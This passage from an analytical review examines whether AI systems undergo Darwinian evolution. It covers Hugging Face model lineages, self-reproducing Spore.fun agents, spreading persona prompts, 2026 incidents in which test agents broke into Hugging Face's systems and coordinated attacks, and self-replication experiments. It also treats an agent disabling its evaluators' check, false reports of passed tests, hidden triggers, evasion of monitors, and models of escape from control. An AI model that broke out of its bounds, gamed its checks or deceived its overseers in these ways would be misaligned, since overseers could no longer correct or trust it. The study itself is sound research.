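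## Evidence of evolution among AI systems in use

Researchers have to reconstruct which AI systems in everyday use came from which, and why some left more descendants than others, because nobody logs every birth and death the way the software running a digital world can. For each way of copying a language model, Hintze asks whether variation is heritable and whether selection leads to improvement. Both questions apply to AI systems in use, where it also matters who controls reproduction.

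### Model families on Hugging Face

The best records come from Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, where developers upload models for others to download and modify. A model's page often names the model it came from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used this information to draw family trees for the site's 1.86 million models.

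In one tree, IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 children, five were fine-tuned versions and 13 were quantised versions, which store each weight less precisely to save space. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own.

Success is also very uneven across the whole site. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child, and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings. Two fine-tuned models picked at random therefore have about a 1 in 152 chance of sharing a parent, which puts the effective population size at roughly 150. This estimate is crude because it treats several years of models as one generation, but it suggests that if a trait changes a model's number of descendants by much less than 1%, whether it spreads depends largely on chance.

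Laufer and colleagues measured family resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, labels such as licence, languages and task. Members of a family had more similar labels than models picked at random. But siblings were more similar to each other than to their parent, which is the opposite of what random mutation would produce. If each child randomly changed 10 of its parent's 100 traits, it would differ from its parent in 10 traits and from a sibling in about 19. Siblings can be more similar to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way.

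Some of the resemblance between models' labels may come from software that fills them in, rather than from the models themselves. The documentation for about 30% of the derived models contains the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Two developers who used the same tool would produce similar descriptions even if their models behaved differently. *LLM DNA* (2025) compares models by their behaviour instead. It places Microsoft's Orca 2 close to Vicuna, although Hugging Face does not record their shared ancestry. Similar training data could also make models behave alike, so this method can suggest descent but not prove it.

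In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually one with fewer restrictions. For example, the licence of Google's Gemma models restricts some uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same terms. When developers replaced this licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Some of these changes may have broken the original terms. Documentation also shrank, with a parent's description on average about twice as long as its child's.

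Laufer and colleagues call these trends drift, but they do not mean random change. They suggest that pressure from the market and from developers' habits outweighs the fear of legal action. That may be right, but the trends are not evidence of selection, because the Price equation counts differences between parents and their children as transmission. If every developer who modified a Gemma model gave it an MIT licence, that licence would become more common even if it had no effect on how many descendants a model left. To show selection, researchers would have to compare the number of descendants of models that differ in a heritable trait and rule out other causes, such as a developer's fame.

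Public model families have copying, heredity, variation and very unequal reproductive success, but it is unclear how much of the inequality is due to inherited traits. People control all the reproduction, since a model on Hugging Face has no descendants until a developer makes one, but no single person or company controls all those developers.

### Spore.fun

Spore.fun is an attempt to start evolution outside a closed simulation. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing power, launched it in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) studied it in *Spore in the Wild* by reading 17,214 posts from the original agent, tracing its descendants' financial transactions and interviewing two of the developers.

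Each agent has its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. When an agent starts running, it issues a tradable cryptocurrency token and uses the proceeds to pay for computing power. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent reproduces. If that doesn't happen within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shuts itself down.

A parent passes on a file of settings, such as how often the offspring posts or how it phrases its prompts, and the program randomly changes them. All the agents use the same language model, so they can differ only in their settings and the contents of their memory.

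The original agent had two offspring, called Adam and Eve. Six agents followed in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, all 13 descendants had stopped running and only the original agent remained. These outcomes don't suggest that inherited changes were improving the agents' chances of survival, though 14 agents are too few to distinguish selection from luck. Hu and Rong report that Adam and Eve had identical code, so no inherited difference could have made one more successful than the other.

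Traders had much more influence. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that speculators put large sums into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost immediately. Other traders, known as snipers, watched for new launches and bought the first tokens before anyone else could, which left the new agent with too little money. An early generation died out this way. The developers wrote a patch that spread the money across seven launches, and later another that abandoned any launch with suspicious early buying.

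Hu and Rong compare this to the arms races in Tierra. But Tierra's hosts became resistant through mutations that spread because their carriers survived, whereas Spore.fun's developers designed the defences and gave them to later agents. Hu and Rong themselves ask whether agents that need so much help are really evolving in the wild.

A developer proposed letting people contribute settings to the agents' offspring. Adam posted that he wanted "no human-interaction features" in his children, while Eve welcomed the idea. The two agents ran the same code but had come to respond differently after a short period of separate experience on X. Tong then wrote different rules for the two lineages. A difference that began in the agents' memories could now affect their descendants, but only because a person had decided that it should.

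Spore.fun falls between Types 3 and 4 in Eiben's scheme. Software made the copies, the developers set the threshold, and a market that nobody controlled determined which agents reached it. The agents ran in sealed parts of a processor that even the hardware's owner could not inspect. But the developers had a switch that could stop any agent, and X could suspend an agent's account.

### Personas that spread through users

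In 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting on Reddit on behalf of characters that the chatbot had taken on in their conversations. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts for *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) and found that many of the characters wrote about spirals, consciousness and the rights of AI systems. Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas.

Many users shared what they called "seeds", which are prompts written to bring out such a persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on a newer version of ChatGPT, and they worked about half the time. Users also made "spores", files that describe a particular persona in enough detail to restart it in a new conversation or on another company's model.

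Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. Most involved GPT-4o, the model many ChatGPT users had at the time. Cases declined noticeably in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days. These observations come from one person's search of public posts, so we can't use them to estimate how common the personas were among all users.

Lopez interprets most of these relationships as parasitic, because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs while getting them to spread more personas. She thinks this probably happened without anyone intending it. A commenter on the article objects that users may have spread the texts out of misguided altruism, believing they were helping a sentient being. Both could be true, since a text can spread through people's kindness and still harm them. But an explanation of why these texts spread has to include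 what users believed about them.

*Persona Parasitology* argues that the pattern of text is what gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely friendly while the text behind it spreads in a way that harms the user. Evolution applies more clearly to the text than to the persona, because text patterns such as seeds and spores are easy to copy exactly, users and chatbots can rewrite them, and some versions may spread more than others.

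However, the personas may resemble each other for a reason other than descent. Lopez notes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to see other people post what they had thought were their own insights. If one widely used model tends to produce the same ideas in certain conversations, similar personas will appear among many users even if no one copies a seed. The decline after GPT-4o's withdrawal also fits this explanation. People certainly passed seeds to one another, but we do not know how many personas came from them.

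*Persona Parasitology* predicts that if selection is strong, distinct strains of personas should emerge within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread on particular websites. If the personas still look much the same in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. A proper test would need dated copies of many seeds and a measure of how far each spread. In a closed experiment, *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that text changed as it passed along a chain of agents, and that some of the surviving versions spread better.

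### Social networks for agents

Agents can also pass text to each other without a user pasting it. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, made this possible on a large scale. It had reported more than 1.5 million agent sign-ups by 2 February 2026, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), which adds that the site had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person ran an account. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Meta acquired Moltbook in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

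Studies of Moltbook found less impressive exchanges than the widely shared screenshots of agents discussing religion and government. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined Moltbook's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. Their language was more formulaic than ordinary English, and 68.1% of distinct messages contained words about identity. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found shallow interactions and much less back-and-forth than on Reddit or Bluesky.

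In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) examined almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments for signs that agents imitated each other's moods. If they did, negative posts should have led to more negativity on later days, but there was little evidence of this. Negative posts attracted many more replies than other posts, but most of those replies were neutral.

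This doesn't rule out the spread of other things, such as instructions that agents save to their memory files. But a mood is unlikely to be inherited, and millions of posts don't show that any one post descended from another. To show evolution, researchers would have to trace a text through successive agents and find that some changes made it spread further.

### The laboratory incidents of 2026

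In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Drawing on the official reports, Chassang (2026) argues in *Interactive Alignment* that the agents' ideas went through something like evolution. The agents had set up a message board where they shared login details and methods of attack. One early agent posted its findings and a mistaken account of how its task was scored. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task read the post and believed the mistaken account. It then organised hundreds of other agents to work on the attack.

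The inherited mistake is good evidence that information spread among the agents, though Chassang notes that the reports do not suggest the agents made full copies of themselves. Selection is harder to establish. The passages he quotes show agents taking up ideas from the board and sometimes rejecting them, as when one agent called the break-in "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. But the passages do not show which of several competing versions of an idea spread furthest, or whether later versions were better at spreading than earlier ones.

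*AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages* (Coleman, 2026), a personal newsletter from November, lists break-ins by Anthropic's and Google's models. It also reports a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These incidents show that agents can act well outside their authority, but no published account of them appears to show selection acting on inherited differences over several generations. More incidents would not by themselves be evidence of evolution, because an agent that breaks into a computer has not evolved if it leaves no descendants, however much damage it does.

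### How near uncontrolled evolution is

In July 2026, Boudry wrote that today's AI systems "have been under total domestication for their entire existence". He was responding to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who had asked in their original paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, and that AI has no such history.

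Müller and colleagues accept that difference. They say they meant that people knew before the pandemic which routes new diseases take to reach humans, and that stricter rules could have limited those routes. They think that self-copying already makes the ecosystem scenario possible, and that AI capabilities are improving too fast for anyone to be confident about the timing.

In tests by Palisade Research, AI agents broke into a computer and set up a working copy of themselves there in 81% of attempts, up from 6% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The computers had weak defences. In May 2026, Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quoted the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this "in the wild" with language models that run locally.

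On 12 October, Anthropic published experiments with cheap internet-connected devices, which often have poor security. Models with fewer than 30 billion weights could perform many of the steps needed to spread, but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic predicted that small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

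Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take Anthropic's warning. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the likelihood was unknown but not zero. Anthropic's forecast extrapolates from a trend in simplified tests, and the last steps may be harder than the earlier ones.

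Even if the forecast is right, a system that spread only by exact copying would not evolve. But Anthropic also describes a worse case, quoted in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic*, in which a swarm of different models spreads in different ways over different kinds of hardware. Such a swarm would have variation from the start. If defenders found some types of model more easily than others, the types they missed would become more common without any mutation. This selection among existing types would not by itself create new abilities.

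The two sides also disagree about how to act under this uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from air pollution. He nevertheless supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

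Boudry is mostly right about the present. In every case with clear evidence of repeated reproduction, people either make the copies or run the system that makes them. "Total" domestication is a little too strong, because traders decided which of Spore.fun's agents could reproduce and nobody supervises the spread of seeds. But Müller and colleagues have the better argument about the future. People's control over reproduction today is weak evidence that they will have it next year, because self-copying could remove it before any evolution takes place.

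| Case | Copying | Inherited variation | Differential success | Who controls reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models on Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the role of inherited traits is unclear | Many independent developers |
| Spore.fun | Yes, for five generations | Yes by design, but Adam and Eve had identical code | Yes, mostly because of traders and developers | Software, under rules and a stop switch set by developers |
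| Seeds and spores | Yes | Likely, but similar personas also arise independently | Not measured | Users, while companies decide which models are available |
| Moltbook | Agents can repeat each other's text | Not established | Not established | Agents and their owners, on a company's platform |
| Laboratory incidents | Ideas spread, but no reports of full copies of agents | Some, in shared messages | Some ideas caught on, but selection over generations not shown | Agents chose which ideas to pass on, in tests run by companies |

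## Whether selection makes AI systems selfish

People still control how AI systems reproduce, but competition could favour systems that harm people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that it probably will. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that developers, customers and regulators can breed obedient AI systems much as people bred obedient dogs. Müller and colleagues objected to this comparison in 2026, and Boudry answered them.

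### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He therefore concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He supports the first premise by arguing that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. He counts it as heredity when a company imitates a rival's design or reuses an old dataset, since both pass on information. On this view selection is certain, and only its strength is in doubt. It will be strong if AI systems change quickly, if many varieties exist, or if companies and countries compete hard.

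For the second premise, he imagines companies that give their agents different rules. One agent must never break the law, while another only has to avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more, and rivals will copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off will also stay in use longer, and one that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

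The extra options also carry a risk. Suppose that breaking the law gives an agent a fraction g more descendants if nobody notices and a fraction L fewer if somebody does. If d is the chance that somebody notices, the average advantage is

(1 − d)g − dL

This is positive only if d is less than g/(g + L). With a gain of 5% and a loss of 50%, law-breaking spreads only if people notice it less than about 9% of the time. Whether it spreads therefore depends on how well people detect it and how severely they respond.

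Hendrycks also argues that competition has been eroding safety for decades. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and language models acquired abilities that their developers had not predicted. This history shows that developers will give up some understanding of a system for better performance. It is weaker evidence of a trend towards selfishness, because a system that nobody understands may still be obedient.

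### Selfishness without a motive

The lancet liver fluke is a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't intend this, but Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it spreads the fluke's genetic information at the expense of others. By the same definition, an AI system that helps similar systems but not people is selfish, because those systems share much of its information.

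He also says that an AI system often behaves selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves a person without a job. This stretches the term a long way, because a spreadsheet that replaced a room of clerks would also be selfish. If any trait that helps a system spread is selfish, the second premise is true almost by definition, but it is no longer alarming, because it would also apply to a patient tutoring program that parents recommend to each other. The argument supports a warning only if the traits that spread tend to harm people, which in the Price equation means a positive covariance between harm and number of descendants.

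Selfishness in this sense does not imply any particular drive. Hendrycks points out that hoarding power can lower an agent's fitness if a rival spends its resources on successors instead. An agent might also sacrifice itself to save others like it.

Evolution also often produces helpful behaviour, but Hendrycks expects the mechanisms that usually produce it to fail between people and very capable AI systems. Reciprocity works while each side has something to offer, but such systems may gain little from trading favours with people, just as people gain little from trading favours with ravens. For groups that include people to outcompete groups of AI systems alone, the people would have to contribute something. Moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths favour people, and AI systems act on them.

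Another mechanism is kin selection, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton described in 1964. A gene for helping relatives spreads if

rB > C

where B is the benefit to the relative, C is the cost to the helper and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For exact copies of an AI system r is 1, and any help worth more than it costs can spread. Between an AI system and a person r is effectively zero, so kinship never favours help. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round but draws the right conclusion from it.)

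Most of these arguments concern AI systems that no longer need people. At present, people pay for the computing power and decide what runs on it, so a system usually leaves descendants only if it is useful to somebody. Farm animals and pets depend on a similar exchange with people.

### Blind and directed selection

Boudry and Friederich object that "natural selection" changes meaning between the two premises. In the first, it covers any process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including dog breeding. The evidence for the second comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. This is evidence of what blind selection can produce, but it doesn't help us predict the temperament of animals bred by people, such as spaniels.

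Boudry and Friederich make the difference more precise using an idea from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. He placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions, so that a population can be more or less typical of Darwinian evolution. The table applies this idea to AI, using some of his dimensions and some that they add.

| Dimension | Typical Darwinian evolution | AI development |
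|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional errors | Exact until someone modifies the copy |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Anything from a reworded prompt to a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Also from other lineages, through merging, distillation and shared methods |
| Causes of success | Mainly the individual's own traits | The system's traits, but also its price, licence and marketing |
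| Direction of selection | None | Set largely by developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. The more foresight guides an evolutionary process, the less Darwinian it is, and the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that blind selection produces.

However, a system's place in this space is a poor guide to its danger. Bacteria share genes freely, and this helps antibiotic resistance spread, even though Boudry and Friederich say that natural selection weakens when lineages share their innovations. Large, planned changes can also speed up evolution, as in Lo and Zhao's model. Foresight helps only with traits that the selectors can see. The designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine directed its selection, but the agent that scored highest had disabled their check.

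Boudry and Friederich argue that selection would not be blind even if advanced AI systems could redesign themselves, because the systems would plan their own evolution. That may be true, but the systems' foresight gives people little protection unless they plan with people's interests in mind.

### What a market can breed

Dog breeders often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, so gentler dogs left more descendants. Boudry and Friederich expect similar pressure on AI systems, because most customers want a system that follows instructions and companies try to remove signs of deceit. They do not claim that domestication makes AI systems safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select the AI systems that kill most effectively.

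Competition can even make a technology safer. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and regulators and companies investigate accidents thoroughly. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich argue that nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would lower its standards.

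Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply, arguing that if one developer breeds out selfish traits and its agents become less competitive, others will sell more competitive ones. By the time the harm is obvious, people may depend on those agents too heavily to withdraw them. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it can fail in more ways and engineers understand it less well, but respond that a technology with many uses will also be tested in many ways.

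The airline example works largely because crashes are public and the customers are among the victims. Customers can breed out faults they notice and dislike, but many users enjoy flattery, and the people who receive spam are not the ones who chose the bot. In those cases, the pressure to remove the fault has to come from someone other than the customer. Boudry himself compares AI systems built to hold users' attention with cigarettes that tobacco companies made as addictive as possible, and he attributes the harm to the pursuit of profit rather than to blind evolution. This is a fair account of who is to blame, but it also means that breeding by people can produce harmful traits on a large scale.

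### Selecting parts or whole systems

Drexler objects that developers select components rather than whole systems. In a passage Boudry quotes, he also points out that one product may call on dozens of models for brief tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity" behind them. A model that runs for three seconds and then stops gains no descendants by resisting shutdown.

Genes are also parts of a larger system, and a gene usually spreads only if the body that carries it survives long enough to reproduce, so selection among genes has produced bodies that avoid danger. Selection among AI components could have a similar effect if their spread depended on the survival of the systems that contain them. This link is weak for training procedures, because developers reuse a procedure when its models score well, whether or not any particular model keeps running.

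The link between selection and self-preservation is stronger for agents that can pass on their settings only while they are running, such as those in Spore.fun. Commercial models may face a weaker form of this selection. OpenAI, for example, restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after users protested its withdrawal. Users' attachment to a model can keep it in service longer, even if it has no tendency to protect itself.

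### Foxes bred for tameness

Belyaev's foxes are the clearest demonstration that selection can produce docility. The experimenters offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and scored its reaction. They then let only about 20% of the females and at most 5% of the males breed. By the sixth generation they needed a new category, the "elite", for pups that whimpered for attention and licked people like dogs. The geneticist Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported these results in 1999:

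| Generation | Share of pups in the elite category |
|---|---|
| 10th | 18% |
| 20th | 35% |
| About 30th to 35th | 70–80% |

The team also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile to people. These results support Boudry and Friederich's claim that the outcome depends on what breeders want. The first foxes came from fur farms, though, so their ancestors had already lived in captivity for generations.

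The experimenters also had an easier job than AI developers. They selected for tameness alone, whereas developers want capability as well. If a breeder gives equal weight to two unrelated traits, each improves only about 71% (1/√2) as fast as it would if selected for alone. If developers care much more about capability, obedience will improve even more slowly. The foxes also presumably did not know which behaviour would get them chosen, whereas an AI system may be able to recognise a test.

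### What remains when animals go feral

Domestication can break down when people stop managing an animal's or plant's reproduction. Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues (2019), in *Getting Back to Nature*, reviewed cases of this in species from pigs and rabbits to rice. They found that such populations can adapt quickly, that many have bred with wild relatives or other domestic varieties, and that the populations do not simply return to the wild form.

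Some traits that people bred into domestic animals are also useful in the wild. A light coat that people had selected in sheep gave feral Soay sheep an advantage. A gene variant for dark coats passed from dogs to wolves and may have spread across a continent because it helps wolves survive. Gering and colleagues suspect that genes for fast growth or high fertility also often help, especially while a feral population is expanding. Other domestic genes seem to be a handicap. In wolves and wild boar that have interbred with domestic animals, the domestic share of the genes is often only about 5–10%.

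A commenter on one of Boudry's essays argues that feral AI would stay fairly docile, because feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than bite them. Exact copying lends this some support, since an AI system's habits do not decay from one copy to the next. But people can fine-tune those habits away, and the habits can also weaken without any training, as they did in the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested. Evidence from feral animals suggests that traits bred for people's benefit last if they also help in the new environment, or at least do little harm there. Skill at coding would probably meet that condition, but a habit of stopping when told to might not.

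### Selecting for intelligence

In a passage Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that animal breeding is a misleading guide to AI because breeders chose traits such as coat colour or milk yield, which did not affect their control over the animals. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may close "the very gap that enables human control".

Boudry answers that programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades, and that the computers now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks that a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence, and that either somebody has to program it or it has to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

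Chess programs show that skill at a task need not bring a wish to escape, but they are a poor test of the claim about control, because even the strongest can only choose moves. An agent that gets better at writing code and persuading people is improving two of the skills it would need to evade its operators. Müller and colleagues are mainly worried about such abilities, whereas Boudry's reply is about how AI systems tend to behave.

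A model's tendency to misbehave need not match its ability to do so. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor but could sometimes evade monitors when asked to. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure both tendency and ability in the same way across many generations of models, and check whether more capable models engage in unauthorised behaviour more or less often.

The gap in intelligence may also matter less than Müller and colleagues suggest in this passage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they also cite the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. People can control cattle but not rabies largely because they decide which cattle breed. A more intelligent AI system is most dangerous if its intelligence lets it take control of which AI systems reproduce.

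### Many selectors with different aims

Müller and colleagues also argue that a model goes through several stages of selection. A company may select for docility, but the platforms that use the model may then select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers. Traits that the company removed could return at these later stages.

Boudry replies that this is still breeding, and also argues that having many different breeders makes a single dangerous type less likely. Dog breeders wanted different things and produced very different dogs, so AI systems with many kinds of users should diverge too.

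This works for the traits that each group wants, but different aims can have the same side effect. Suppose ten groups of developers each select for a different skill, and the skills are unrelated. With the figures used earlier for correlated responses (the best 10% become parents and heritability is 0.81), each group improves its own skill by 1.42 standard deviations per generation, but each skill improves by only 0.14 when averaged over all ten groups. Suppose also that a tendency to ignore restrictions has a genetic correlation of 0.2 with every skill. That tendency rises by 0.28 in every group, and therefore by 0.28 on average, although nobody selected for it.

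We do not know whether real AI systems have such a shared side effect. The loss of caution that Shao and colleagues found in agents with different jobs fits the idea, but it mostly arose without selection among variants. A better test would be to compare models that many developers have adapted for unrelated purposes with their parent models, and check whether the same unwanted traits increased in most of them. The test would also require that the developers chose which versions to build on for reasons linked to those traits.

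### Testing by behaviour alone

Müller and colleagues say that evaluation of complex AI systems will "inevitably be 'phenotypic'", meaning that testers will judge a system by its behaviour because they cannot understand its inner workings. Such tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Müller and colleagues add that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability increases the risk.

Boudry agrees that this is probably true and somewhat risky, but points out that for thousands of years breeders likewise selected dogs by appearance and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich mention the accidents that could result, such as potato varieties that became poisonous when a dormant gene turned back on.

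The problem is worse with AI because models are copied exactly and used heavily. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses. Its chance of passing 10,000 tests without failing is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. If people use it ten million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. A dog breeder who overlooks a dangerous temperament has one dangerous dog and perhaps its litter, whereas every copy of the model has the same fault from the start. However, a company that finds a fault in a closed model can correct all the copies on its own servers at once. It cannot do this for open-weight models that others have downloaded.

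"Inevitably" may be too strong, because researchers can already trace some of what happens inside a model. To measure how much this helps, one team can plant a hidden fault in a model and another can try to find it, first from behaviour alone and then with access to the model's internal activity. If the second method reliably finds rare faults that the first misses, AI developers will have an advantage that dog breeders lacked until modern genetics.

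### Evolved deception and imitated deception

In their original paper, Müller and colleagues said that AI systems already show skill at deception, and that hidden triggers, which are cues that make a model switch to different behaviour, survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry complains that they give no reference. In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 2024, Anthropic and its collaborators planted triggers in models and found that safety training failed to remove them. This is evidence that a hidden trait can persist, but not that selection would produce one.

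Boudry argues that today's language models only appear to deceive. They have learned from texts in which people lie, so they continue a story about a treacherous machine with treachery, just as they declare love in a romance. In biology, deception benefits the deceiver's own survival or reproduction. He says deception brings no comparable benefit to a deployed model, because its future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

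The Darwin Gödel Machine provides an example of each kind. Imitation could explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false reports of passed tests, since reports of passed tests often come next in logs of programming work. The agent that disabled the check for false reports is different, because its chance of leaving offspring depended on misleading the evaluators, whether or not it had any aim.

Boudry's claim about commercial models is therefore factual and could turn out to be wrong. If users give higher ratings to answers that flatter or mislead them, and developers use those ratings to decide which models to build on, successful deception does lead to more descendants. Boudry replies that companies retrain deceptive models and select against deception, and he cites the policy analyst Will Rinehart, who finds that newer models score better on tests of alignment. But retraining can remove only the deception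 that developers detect and, as with Ofria's digital organisms, may favour whatever they miss.

Boudry and Friederich also suspect that it is circular to explain the origin of selfishness by deception, because an AI system that hides selfish aims to pass a test must already have them. This is a good objection to scenarios in which a scheming system fools its breeders, but it does not apply to Ofria's organisms, which had no aims to hide.

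In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or emerged from training. They are right about the immediate danger, but the origin of the deception affects what is likely to happen next. Deception learned by imitation should depend heavily on cues in the prompt, and should become rarer if researchers remove the cues that make a scenario read like a story. Deception that selection favours should become more common over successive generations, especially where it earns higher ratings and developers do not look for it.

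## How incomplete control selects for escape, and what harm could follow

A measure that removes most of a population can leave behind the members best able to avoid it. Antibiotics often do this to bacteria, and Müller and colleagues expect controls on evolving AI to do the same.

### An infection that came back

*Rapid evolution and host immunity drive the rise and fall of carbapenem resistance* (Wheatley, Diaz Caballero and colleagues, 2021) describes a 60-year-old patient on a ventilator in a Seville hospital, with pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. On day 2 of the study, each millilitre of fluid from the patient's airway contained more than 10,000 of the bacteria. Doctors started several antibiotics, of which meropenem and colistin probably killed the most bacteria. By day 4 the count had fallen below 40, the lowest number the test could detect.

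By day 12 the bacteria were growing again. They descended from the original strain, but many had new mutations that made meropenem less effective. The average concentration of meropenem needed to stop their growth in the laboratory rose from 9.6 milligrams per litre at the start to 29.3 on day 13, although the patient had received the drug for only two days.

The antibiotics had little effect on the bacteria in the patient's gut, and resistance there did not rise. A drug strongly favours resistant bacteria only where it kills many of the others. Resistance in the lungs later declined. Some of the most resistant mutants grew more slowly than competing bacteria and became less common after the meropenem treatment ended, and the patient's immune system eventually suppressed the rest.

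*Rapid expansion and extinction of antibiotic resistance mutations during treatment* reports similar rises and falls in seven patients on ventilators. When doctors changed the antibiotic, rare resistance mutations could become nearly 40 times as common within 5 to 12 days. Mutations that gave resistance to drugs the patients were not receiving became rarer or disappeared.

### From antibiotics to AI

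In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues argue that any attempt to control evolving AI, "unless 100% efficient", will select for the ability to get round it. This is right if AI systems differ in heritable ways that affect whether the control catches them. For example, a scanner that looks for a certain file name misses copies that use another name, so those copies become more common. But a control that deleted half of all copies at random would not favour any of them.

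Even under selection for escape, the whole population may die out before any member escapes. In *Impeding pathways of intrinsic resistance in Escherichia coli confers antibiotic sensitization*, researchers exposed 30 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to the antibiotic trimethoprim for five rounds of growth, carrying only 1% of each population over to the next round. Eight populations survived at the lowest dose that normally stops growth, one at twice that dose, and none at four times that dose.

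### Estimating the chance of escape

In biology, evolutionary rescue occurs when a shrinking population adapts quickly enough to avoid extinction. *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* (Orr and Unckless, 2014) estimates how likely this is, and *Surviving environmental change* (Tanaka and Wahl, 2022) gives a version of the formula that is easy to apply to AI.

Suppose a control makes a population of N copies shrink by a fraction d in each generation. There are N copies at first, then N(1 − d), then N(1 − d)², and so on, which adds up to N/d copies before the population dies out. An escape variant is one with a heritable trait that lets it keep reproducing despite the control. If each copy produces one with probability u, about Nu/d escape variants will arise. Many new lineages die out through bad luck while they are still rare, so let p be the probability that an escape variant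 establishes itself. The expected number of successful escapes is then Nup/d, and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−Nup/d)

If there are 10,000 copies and half are lost in each generation, with u = 0.0001 and p = 0.2, the expected number of escapes is 0.4 and the chance of at least one is 33%. With 100 copies, that chance is 0.4%. The table keeps u and p the same and varies the number of copies and how fast the control works.

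| Copies at the start | Loss per generation | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 18% |
| 100 | 50% | 0.4% |

A slow control is the most dangerous because it gives the population many generations to produce an escape variant. Even a control that removes every ordinary copy at once has an 18% chance of failing, since one of the 10,000 copies may produce an escape variant before it disappears. A control would therefore have to work against variants that do not exist yet to be "100% efficient".

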